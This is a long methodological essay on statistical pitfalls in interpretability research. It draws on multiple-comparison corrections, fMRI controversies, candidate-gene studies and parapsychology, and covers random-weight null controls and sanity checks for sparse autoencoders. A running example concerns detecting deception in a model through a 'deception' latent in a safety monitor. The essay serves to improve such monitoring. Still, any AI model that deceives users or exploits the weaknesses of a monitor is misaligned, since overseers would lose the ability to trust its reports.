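Interpretability researchers can easily make the mistake that the dead salmon study demonstrated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a search of a language model with random weights, in which parts of the activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive. The search did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the paper predicts that the correlations would disappear if it did.

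### Accepting a known share of false hits

A researcher who wants a list of promising latents may be willing to accept a few bad ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher accepts. To hold it at a chosen level $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

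The researcher then accepts the first $k$ results. Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and the 200th smallest p-value in the dictionary is the last to pass, at just under $200 \times 0.05 / 65{,}536 \approx 0.00015$. About ten useless latents would fall below that value by chance, so roughly 5 per cent of the 200 accepted are false. If only ten latents had fallen below 0.00015, the researcher would have no reason to accept any of them at that threshold, since that many would be expected by chance alone.

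The 5 per cent false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole. A researcher who writes a paper about the most striking of the 200 latents may easily have picked one of the ten expected false discoveries. The Bonferroni threshold is safer for a claim about a single latent. The looser false discovery rate method suits choosing latents for a monitor, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### When the correction is wrong

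By the 2010s most fMRI researchers were correcting for multiple comparisons, usually by testing the size of whole clusters. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked whether these corrections worked. They took scans of people who had been given no task, pretended there had been one, and ran 3 million random group analyses with the three most popular software packages. Any "activation" had to be false, so if the corrections worked, about 5 per cent of the analyses should have reported one.

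*Cluster failure* (2016) reported that tests of single voxels were conservative, but the cluster tests were invalid. To form clusters, researchers first choose a p-value cutoff that each voxel must pass. With a lenient cutoff of 0.01, half or more of the analyses could find a false cluster. A cutoff of 0.001 produced far fewer false clusters, though the error rate was still almost always above 5 per cent.

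The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve and that the scan is equally smooth everywhere. In real brains, distant voxels resemble each other more than the curve predicts, and smoothness varies from place to place, so noise forms large clusters more often than the software calculated. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to Eklund's group, argues that the method fails only with a low cutoff and that the theory behind it already implied this.

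The original article also overstated the damage by seeming to cast doubt on all 40,000 published fMRI studies, a number the press repeated. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the lenient cutoff and that 13,000 had used no correction at all. He did not call the 3,500 papers wrong, because a strong effect would survive a biased p-value.

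A permutation test avoids the assumptions about smoothness. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles which people belong to which group, repeats the whole analysis thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the real data counts as significant only if it is larger than 95 per cent of those. In Eklund's data, this gave the intended error rate for comparisons between groups but sometimes failed for tests of a single group. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced much of the problem to breathing, heartbeat and other bodily signals that people in a scanner share. They had to retrain a data-cleaning program on the noisiest of their three datasets to get the correct error rate there.

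The same test would suit a dictionary of latents. The researcher randomly swaps the labels "deceptive" and "honest" within each pair of transcripts, recalculates every latent's score and records the best one. After many repetitions, the recorded scores show how high the best score among 65,536 latents tends to be when the labels are meaningless. Because the calculation uses the real activations, it accounts for overlap between latents. The researcher must swap labels for whole transcripts because tokens from one conversation share a topic and a style. If twenty transcripts contain 50,000 tokens, shuffling the tokens' labels individually would treat twenty pieces of evidence as 50,000.

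### Choosing and measuring with the same data

Correction helps establish that an effect exists, but estimating its size is a separate problem. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed this problem in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* because some published correlations looked impossibly high. Two noisy measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. Vul and colleagues put reliability at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, which gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between brain activity and distress at social rejection, and another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

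Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers linking brain activity to a trait how they had calculated their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had searched for voxels that correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this method with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. About 100 voxels pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance. With only ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.72 to pass, so the reported correlation must be high and the scatterplot looks clean, even though the true correlation is zero.

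Selection can also create a spurious difference between groups. In one of the surveyed papers, activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked that spot because it correlated with jealousy in men, so luck had inflated the men's figure and not the women's. A second region, picked for its correlation in women, showed the opposite pattern. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake when comparing two models. A latent chosen because it tracks deception in one model's transcripts will tend to track it less well in another's, even if the models are equally deceptive.

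*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, defends the whole-brain search as a valid, single-step way to find regions related to a trait. This is a fair defense of the claim that a relationship exists, provided the correction for multiple comparisons was sound, but not of the correlation's reported size. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated and blamed mainly the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. With ten people, tightening the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the smallest correlation that can pass from 0.72 to 0.85. With 100 people, a correlation of about 0.3 passes the stricter test. A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer false findings but inflates the correlations that pass, unless the sample also grows.

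### What fresh data correct

The best of many latents looks better than it is for the same reason. Write a latent's measured effect as $y = \theta + e$, where $\theta$ is the true effect and $e$ is luck. A researcher who picks the largest $y$ will usually pick a latent with a large $e$. If true effects vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$, luck adds variance $\sigma^2$ and both follow a normal curve, the best estimate of the true effect is

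$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, y$$

When luck contributes as much variance as real differences do, a researcher should expect half the effect to vanish on new data.

Suppose we test 65,536 independent latents on 100 pairs of transcripts, and all of them are useless for detecting deception. The best one will typically be more active on the deceptive side in about 71 pairs, enough to look like a moderately good deception detector. On 100 new pairs, its expected score is 50, no better than chance.

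Fresh data also make the test easier to pass, because the researcher no longer has to correct for the whole search:

| Latents tested on 100 new pairs | Threshold for each | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen beforehand | 0.05 | 59 |
| Ten, chosen beforehand | 0.005 | 64 |
| All 65,536 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 75 |

A real but imperfect latent that is more active on the deceptive side in 65 per cent of pairs has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring 75 or more and better than a 90 per cent chance of scoring 59 or more. It is hard to pick out in the original search, because about 115 useless latents will also score 65 or more. The search therefore needs plenty of data too, and a researcher with a fixed supply of transcripts has to decide how many to use for it.

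Vul and colleagues recommended using half the scans to choose the voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. They also suggested choosing voxels by a rule that ignores the trait. In a simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, a difference that was truly zero came out significant at p < 0.01 when the same data were used to define a region and measure its response. Using independent data removed the distortion. But if a researcher checks the held-out half, adjusts the label and checks it again, that half is no longer independent because it has become part of the search.

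### Seventy teams, one dataset

Even with a careful correction, researchers still have to choose how to do the rest of the analysis. To measure how much those choices matter, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk, along with nine hypotheses about specific brain regions. They asked each team to analyse the data as it normally would, with a correction for the whole brain, and to answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

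*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) reports that no two teams used the same procedure. On one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant result, and on three others only 6 per cent did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent reported one, so a reader who saw only one team's paper could have reached either conclusion. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. Researchers who bet on the outcome greatly overestimated how many teams would find an effect. Those who hadn't analysed the data expected an average of 69 per cent, but the actual average was below a third.

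The teams' whole-brain maps, before thresholding, agreed better than their conclusions did. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps, and pooling the maps gave significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Much of the disagreement therefore arose late, when each team turned a similar map into a yes-or-no answer, although applying one common threshold and one definition of each region did not remove it. On two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were roughly the reverse of everyone else's, and at least four of those teams had mistakenly failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from the effect of doing the task.

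Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues proposed that researchers share their maps without thresholds, publish their code and run several reasonable analyses on the same data. For a dictionary of latents, the equivalent of sharing these maps would be to publish every latent's score, including those that failed. Readers could then see whether the "deception" latent scored far above the others or barely passed a threshold that another team would have set differently. Agreement between teams may be better in some fields. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar exercise with optical brain imaging, in which at least 80 per cent of groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

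### Candidate genes

Psychiatric geneticists once searched for the causes of depression by picking a gene that might plausibly affect it and checking whether one version was more common in people with depression than in people without it. The gene for the serotonin transporter was an obvious candidate because common antidepressants act on that protein. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and different groups' results seldom agreed.

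Pooling studies didn't settle the matter. Of 26 genes with meta-analyses, seven were significant at p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 26 tests, but it would produce about ten in 200, and the genes with enough studies to pool were probably among those with promising early results. Five meta-analyses of one variant in the serotonin transporter gene estimated that it raised the odds of depression by 5 to 20 per cent. The smallest meta-analysis gave the largest estimate, as one would expect if small samples exaggerate the effects that reach significance.

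A large later study by Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most popular candidate genes for depression from three decades of work and found little evidence for any of them, as *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* recounts. There had been plausible explanations of how each gene might cause depression, which probably made the problem worse, since a good explanation encourages researchers to believe a weak result.

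Geneticists moved to genome-wide association studies, which test common variants across the whole genome. The usual significance threshold is $5 \times 10^{-8}$, a Bonferroni correction for testing about a million independent variants. Researchers then look for the same association in a separate sample, which exposes chance findings and gives a fairer estimate of the effect. Because the size of the search is fixed in advance, nobody has to guess how many genes were tested and never reported.

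In 2015, the review *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* reported that genome-wide studies had not clearly identified any variants for depression either. Geneticists kept the strict threshold and collected far larger samples. The 2026 review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports dozens to hundreds of places in the genome linked to depression, each with a very small effect. The candidate-gene studies had looked for a few important genes, but no such genes seem to exist for depression.

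Picking out a latent because its label sounds right is similar to candidate-gene research. The geneticists' experience suggests searching the whole dictionary, with a threshold corrected for the number of latents tested, even if the early searches find nothing. It also suggests that a concept like deception may be spread thinly over many latents, in which case a large reported effect for any single latent deserves suspicion.

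### The many meanings of neuron 221

Researchers can mislabel a pattern even when it survives every statistical correction. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed 624,712 sentences from four collections of text to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron.

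Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, such as a wartime air battle and talks about a football stadium. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label, but the label would have been different for each collection.

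To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the randomly drawn sets, so the top sentences did have something in common. But they also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

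Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this largely by geometry. The model places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence about songs lies far out in some direction, its neighbours will too, and the top ten will share a theme whatever the direction means. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest out in a given direction differs between collections. Unusual sentences also contribute. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the model's 768 neurons. The illusion persisted, however, when the researchers removed the outliers. Annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since one found about three times as many per direction as another.

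The same study found some directions with a consistent meaning, although lists of top sentences were a poor way to find them. It sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen by chance 1.7 per cent of the time. Between 23 and 30 per cent of the pairings of a neuron with a word passed this test in any one collection. Only 1.9 per cent passed in all four, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

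These experiments used one older model and only 25 neurons, and they concerned whole sentences, so the 80 per cent figure may not carry over to the latents of a modern SAE. But the labels that Cunningham and colleagues later printed scored very unevenly on other text, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites further work in which SAEs often failed to generalise. Neither result shows how much harm comes from reading only the strongest examples, because a label can fail for other reasons.

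That harm is easy to see in a monitor. Ten sentences are about 0.005 per cent of the collection of novels. If a monitor flagged the most active one per cent, as Anthropic's did with its reference set, it would flag nearly 2,000 sentences from that collection, but the label would be based on only ten of them. Testing the label on held-out sentences from the same novels wouldn't show whether it fits only novels.

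A better procedure is to draw examples from several kinds of text and from the whole range of activity, write the label from some of them, and use it to predict the latent's activity on the rest. The researcher should also include passages where the label applies but the latent might be inactive. The label "Questions about songs" for neuron 221 would have failed this test on a page of Wikipedia.

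## Running the analysis where there is nothing to find

Rhine compared his subjects' scores with a score calculated from chance, which can rule out only luck. A researcher can instead run a null control by repeating the whole procedure, including the data handling and the statistics, on something known to lack the ability or mechanism in question. A faulty instrument, a software mistake or an overlooked regularity in the data can then show up in the control.

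### A laser with nobody watching

The parapsychologist Dean Radin has reported in several studies that people can influence a beam of light by paying attention to it. A laser shines through two narrow slits, and the light from them overlaps to form bright and dark bands. A camera records the bands while a volunteer alternately concentrates on the apparatus and relaxes. Radin estimated the effect at about 0.001 per cent of the light's intensity.

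*False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness* (Walleczek and von Stillfried, 2019) describes a replication that Radin carried out for a foundation. The foundation had helped fund the original experiment, and Walleczek was its scientific director. Radin fixed the predictions and the analysis program in advance, and a code hid which results belonged to which condition until the program had run.

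Each 20-minute session contained 20 trials, each with two 30-second periods. The computer told the volunteer to concentrate and then relax, to relax and then concentrate, or to do the same thing twice, with the kinds of trial in random order. Radin predicted that the light would be dimmer during concentration, so the difference between the two periods would go in opposite directions in the two mixed kinds of trial, and there would be no difference in the others. Before or after every session, the equipment ran through the same sequence of trials with nobody there. The 250 sessions with volunteers and 250 sham sessions contained 10,000 trials in total.

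Neither predicted effect appeared with volunteers present, but one appeared in the sham sessions. On trials labelled "concentrate, then relax", the light differed in the predicted direction by about 0.016 per cent (z = −2.02, p = 0.021), more than ten times the effect Radin had claimed for human attention. Walleczek and von Stillfried call this a false-positive rate of 50 per cent because one of the two predicted effects appeared. They do not mean that half of all sham runs produce false positives.

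In a commentary on *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*, Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) objected that the study made eight comparisons, four with volunteers and four without. At a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34 per cent. After they controlled the false discovery rate, none of the eight was significant. They added that the analysis program also tested whether the light became more variable, and that one of these tests, run with volunteers, remained significant after correction.

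Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020) replied in *Response* that they had tested a separate prediction on each set of trials, so no correction was needed. They also said that Radin had added the variability test to the program years after the planned analysis was complete. The foundation had kept the plan on a password-protected server, so outsiders could not look up which version came first.

Neither side's arithmetic seems quite right. Only two of the sham results could have been mistaken for Radin's effect, so the correction should be for two tests rather than eight or one. The probability that at least one of the two would reach p = 0.021 or below by chance is $1 - 0.979^2$, or about 4 per cent, which is borderline.

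Another detail suggests that the result was due to chance. With nobody in the room, "concentrate, then relax" and "concentrate twice" were only labels for randomly chosen minutes of recording. Laser drift within each minute should have shifted both kinds of trial in the same direction, but the "concentrate twice" trials shifted the other way (z = +1.83). One series of sham sessions is not enough to distinguish a chance result from a fault in the experiment.

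### An error inside the p-value

Another of Radin's experiments shows more clearly what a null control can catch. Volunteers took part over the internet in 2013 and 2014, and a computer connected at regular intervals to go through the same procedure as a control. *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data* (Tremblay, 2019) covers 8,655 of these sessions, about two thirds of them the computer's.

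The original analysis had discarded the highest and lowest values and then resampled the rest to estimate how much the average might vary by chance. Discarding the extremes first makes the data look less variable than they are, so the p-values come out too small. If researchers trim a fifth of bell-shaped data first, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent gives false positives about 16 per cent of the time. Tremblay credits von Stillfried and Walleczek with pointing out the mistake. Resampling first and then trimming each sample corrects it.

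With the corrected procedure, and allowing for 26 possible delays between an instruction and its effect, the volunteers' 2013 sessions were not significant in the band of light Radin had analysed (p = 0.07). The computer's sessions were significant two bands away (p = 0.007). When Tremblay also corrected for all 19 bands, the volunteers' and computer's results for that year both had p-values of about 0.1. Someone who saw only the volunteers' data might have taken the odd patterns for hints of psi, but the computer, which had no attention to direct, produced equally odd ones.

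A stricter threshold or a longer experiment would not have fixed the trimming error, because the calculation of chance was wrong. Running enough sets of sham data through the program used for the real data would show that it produces significant results too often.

### Networks that never learned anything

Interpretability researchers can create a more thorough null control than an empty room by replacing a network's weights with random numbers and repeating the whole analysis. Nothing they find in the randomized network can be a result of training.

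Researchers first used this idea widely with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible for a classifier with randomised weights. If a map looks the same with trained and randomised weights, it doesn't show what the classifier learned.

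Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same with SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each one. They compared five versions of every model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
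- a model in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar model that kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token
- a trained model that received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote labels from example passages. Using only the label, it then judged whether marked tokens in a passage were in the right places. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. This method is related to the auto-interpretability score that Cunningham and colleagues used, but takes less compute.

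On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped from layer to layer. Only the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. The randomised versions did somewhat worse in the smaller models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations with broadly similar accuracy. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training text for some models, and when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAE for others.

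The version with inconsistent embeddings had fully trained weights, so its result suggests that good scores depended more on each word having a consistent representation than on the network having learned anything. The quality of the SAE also had little effect on the score. A very small SAE on the trained billion-parameter model reconstructed the activations much worse than a normal one, but its labels scored about the same.

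Two latents in the randomised models were each responding only to a string of letters, but their labels added meaning that wasn't there. One latent was most active on the token "Stark", in passages about the town of Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". The other was active on "Christian", twice in references to Hans Christian Andersen and once in a passage about Christian leaders. Its label mentioned nouns "often related to religion or technology".

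Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. If a fraction $p_t$ of a latent's activity in its strongest examples falls on token $t$, the entropy of its activity is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise this way, which suggests that their latents still responded to only one or a few tokens, even in the late layers.

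Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, because the version with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy and labels that explained nothing. High entropy combined with a good score was more informative. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens usually had worse labels. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Averaging the scores of 100 latents had hidden this difference.

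### What a random network passes on

Not every latent from a random network is a false positive. The "Stark" latent does respond to "Stark", so a label describing it that way would be accurate. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be faithfully describing what a random network does, which is to pass on structure from its input.

They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few features, with sparse coefficients $\mathbf{z}$, directions given by the columns of a matrix $D$, and a little noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

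$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The result is again a sparse sum of the same features, now with directions given by $WD$, so an SAE may be able to find them after the multiplication as well as before. Words are already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most of a text. Random layers may also add apparent structure. When Heap and colleagues passed patternless noise through a small random network, its output was almost as easy to reconstruct from a few latents as output from data with real sparse features. They don't know which mechanism matters more in transformers.

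The objection is sound, but it limits what the original finding can show. If a researcher claims only that a latent tracks the word "trainers", finding a similar latent in a random network does not undermine that claim. But a high score does not support the claim that a model has learned a concept such as deception if an untrained network can match it. Similarly, in the sham sessions of Radin's experiment, the camera may have recorded a real difference in the light, but no volunteer could have caused it.

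### Dictionaries with frozen parts

An SAE trained on a network may not find what the network has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the network intact and randomising part of the SAE. In the SAEs they used, an encoder determines how active each latent is, and a decoder holds the directions that the SAE adds up to reconstruct the activations. They froze the encoder at random values in one baseline and the decoder in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 would mean no change).

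They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. In sparse probing, they found the latent that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified them. Guessing would score 0.5. In a causal editing test, they changed the latents for a word such as "Paris" to try to make the model place the city in Japan while still treating its inhabitants as French speakers. The score averaged success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

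Korznikov and colleagues report 0.87 for a frozen baseline against 0.90 for a trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, they chose the baseline separately for each measure. For one common type of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma, the full results look less even:

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
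|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that there was no difference.

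The soft-frozen baseline, which came closest overall, is also less random than it sounds, because training could have turned its latents a long way towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within reach of any of its directions is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the baseline could hardly have learned real features. But a direction can be useful without reaching a feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature at right angles to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

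The frozen encoder is a stricter test of labels, because a label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so learning improved the labels considerably. Still, almost a third of the random activation patterns got a fairly good label, much as Bolukbasi's annotators kept finding themes in random directions.

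These baselines are probably most useful for exposing weak tests. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for a fully trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves the other facts but fails to change the intended one. A researcher who saw only the 0.527 might have thought the trained SAE was doing moderately well.

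### Planting an answer

A researcher can also test a method on data that contain a known answer. Radin's experiment can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how to produce the supposed effect on demand. But Korznikov and colleagues could do it for SAEs. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, then checked how many of the original directions it had found.

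When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only three. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. TopK allows a fixed number of active latents for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's rigid limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

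In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. If real networks behave similarly, missing rare features would be a serious weakness in a safety monitor, because a model may deceive its users only rarely.

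It is hard to know how far these results carry over, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another and real ones don't. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, but on real Gemma activations its frozen baselines remained competitive with the trained version, as they had for the other SAE types. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while getting the features almost entirely wrong.

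### Counting the null runs

Heap and colleagues mostly compared one trained SAE with one SAE for each kind of randomised network. To say how unusual a trained network's score is, a researcher needs many null runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works for any method with a numerical score. The researcher calculates the score $T$ for the real network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks, and computes

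$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as } T}{B + 1}$$

If the real network were no different from the randomised ones, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all $B + 1$ scores, so its chance of ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$. With 20 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. With 100 runs, it is about 0.01. If two of 100 null scores equal or beat the real one, p is 3/101, or 0.03.

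The test makes no assumption about how the scores vary. Like the permutation test, it accounts for a search if the researcher repeats the search in every null run and compares the best real score with the best score from each null run.

The paper applies the test to probes for sentiment. A simple probe trained on activations from BERT with random weights could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, on sentences it had not seen in training. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Words like "awful" are more common in bad reviews, and a random network represents each word consistently.

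In the paper, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. In a test on parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the randomised copies, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer.

Because the sentiment probe did not beat the null, its accuracy alone is no evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. But a failure to beat the null does not prove that the trained network lacks the information or computes nothing relevant. The probe used 1,000 sentences, and a larger sample might have confirmed the upward trend.

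Null runs take little compute for probes but more for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so 20 null runs would take about ten days on the same machine. That is reasonable for a claim about safety but too long for every passing idea.

### Choosing what to randomise

Random weights are only one possible null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others and stresses that they suit different questions, so researchers should report which one they used and why it fits their claim.

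| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Explanation that a better real score counts against |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The text and the network's design | The text and the design are enough to produce the result |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The trained embeddings as well | The information was already in the embeddings |
| The weights of one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | The result doesn't depend on that block |
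| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the network's own neurons |
| The labels on the examples, by shuffling | The activations | The result is luck, or the probe can fit anything |
| The checkpoint, by using one from early in training | The design and whatever the network learned early | The pattern was there before most of the training |

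Some of these nulls are useless for some claims. A random rotation is a good test of whether individual neurons are special, but an ordinary linear probe can be rotated to match the activations and get the same score. Shuffling the labels tests whether a result is due to luck, but not whether it comes from structure in the text, so the probe on the random BERT could easily pass. An early checkpoint is a demanding comparison for a sophisticated ability, but it is unfair for a simple feature that a network learns almost immediately, because the checkpoint may already have it.

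None of the nulls in the table can show which of two learned concepts a latent responds to. In the earlier example, a latent labelled "deception" might really respond to role-play. If a network must be trained to recognise role-play, the latent will outperform a random network whichever label is right.

### When training made a difference

Random networks don't always do as well as trained ones. Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. This fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks that processed chess games than from random ones.

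Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts are less closely tied to sparse features of the input. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is already a sparse, meaningful feature of the input, so a random network can pass it on. A fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare and depends on where several pieces stand, so a random network would have to compute it.

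*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, probes on the trained model predicted location far better than probes on any of the 100 randomised versions. Much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings, but the later layers had learned to preserve and improve it.

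If the deceptive transcripts used to test a "deception" latent contain words like "secretly" and the honest ones don't, a randomised network may separate them too. A better test uses the same sentence in both transcripts, where it is a lie in one and true in the other depending on what the model read several paragraphs earlier. Individual words are then much less useful for telling the transcripts apart, so a randomised network should score close to chance. A latent in the trained network that still separates them is much more likely to reflect something the model learned.

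## Blinding the people and programs that judge

A randomised network can show that a result doesn't depend on training, but somebody still has to judge whether a label fits, and that person usually hopes it does. Blinding keeps people and programs from having information that would let this hope affect the result. Several people or programs in an experiment may need blinding, and if only one is blinded, the others can still bias the result.

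| Who is blind | In a telepathy experiment | In a study of a latent | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person guessing has no ordinary way to learn the target | The model can't tell that it is in a test | A right answer for the wrong reason |
| Experimenter | Whoever sits with the guesser doesn't know the target | Whoever writes the test passages doesn't know the proposed label | Accidental hints, or tests that suit the label |
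| Judge | Whoever compares the guess with the possible targets doesn't know which is right | Whoever applies the label doesn't know where the latent was active | Generous scoring |
| Analyst | Whoever does the statistics doesn't know which sessions were shams | Whoever sets the thresholds doesn't know which transcripts are deceptive | Choosing the analysis that gives the wanted answer |

Parapsychologists call it leakage when information reaches a subject or judge by an ordinary route the experimenter overlooked. Much of the field's history consists of critics finding leaks and experimenters closing them.

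### Thin cards and visible coordinates

In the simplest telepathy test, one person thinks of something and another guesses what it is. If the sender chooses freely, two people who think alike will match more often than chance predicts, as the listeners in Zenith's radio experiment did when a popular sequence came up. Choosing the target at random removes this problem and justifies the probability calculation.

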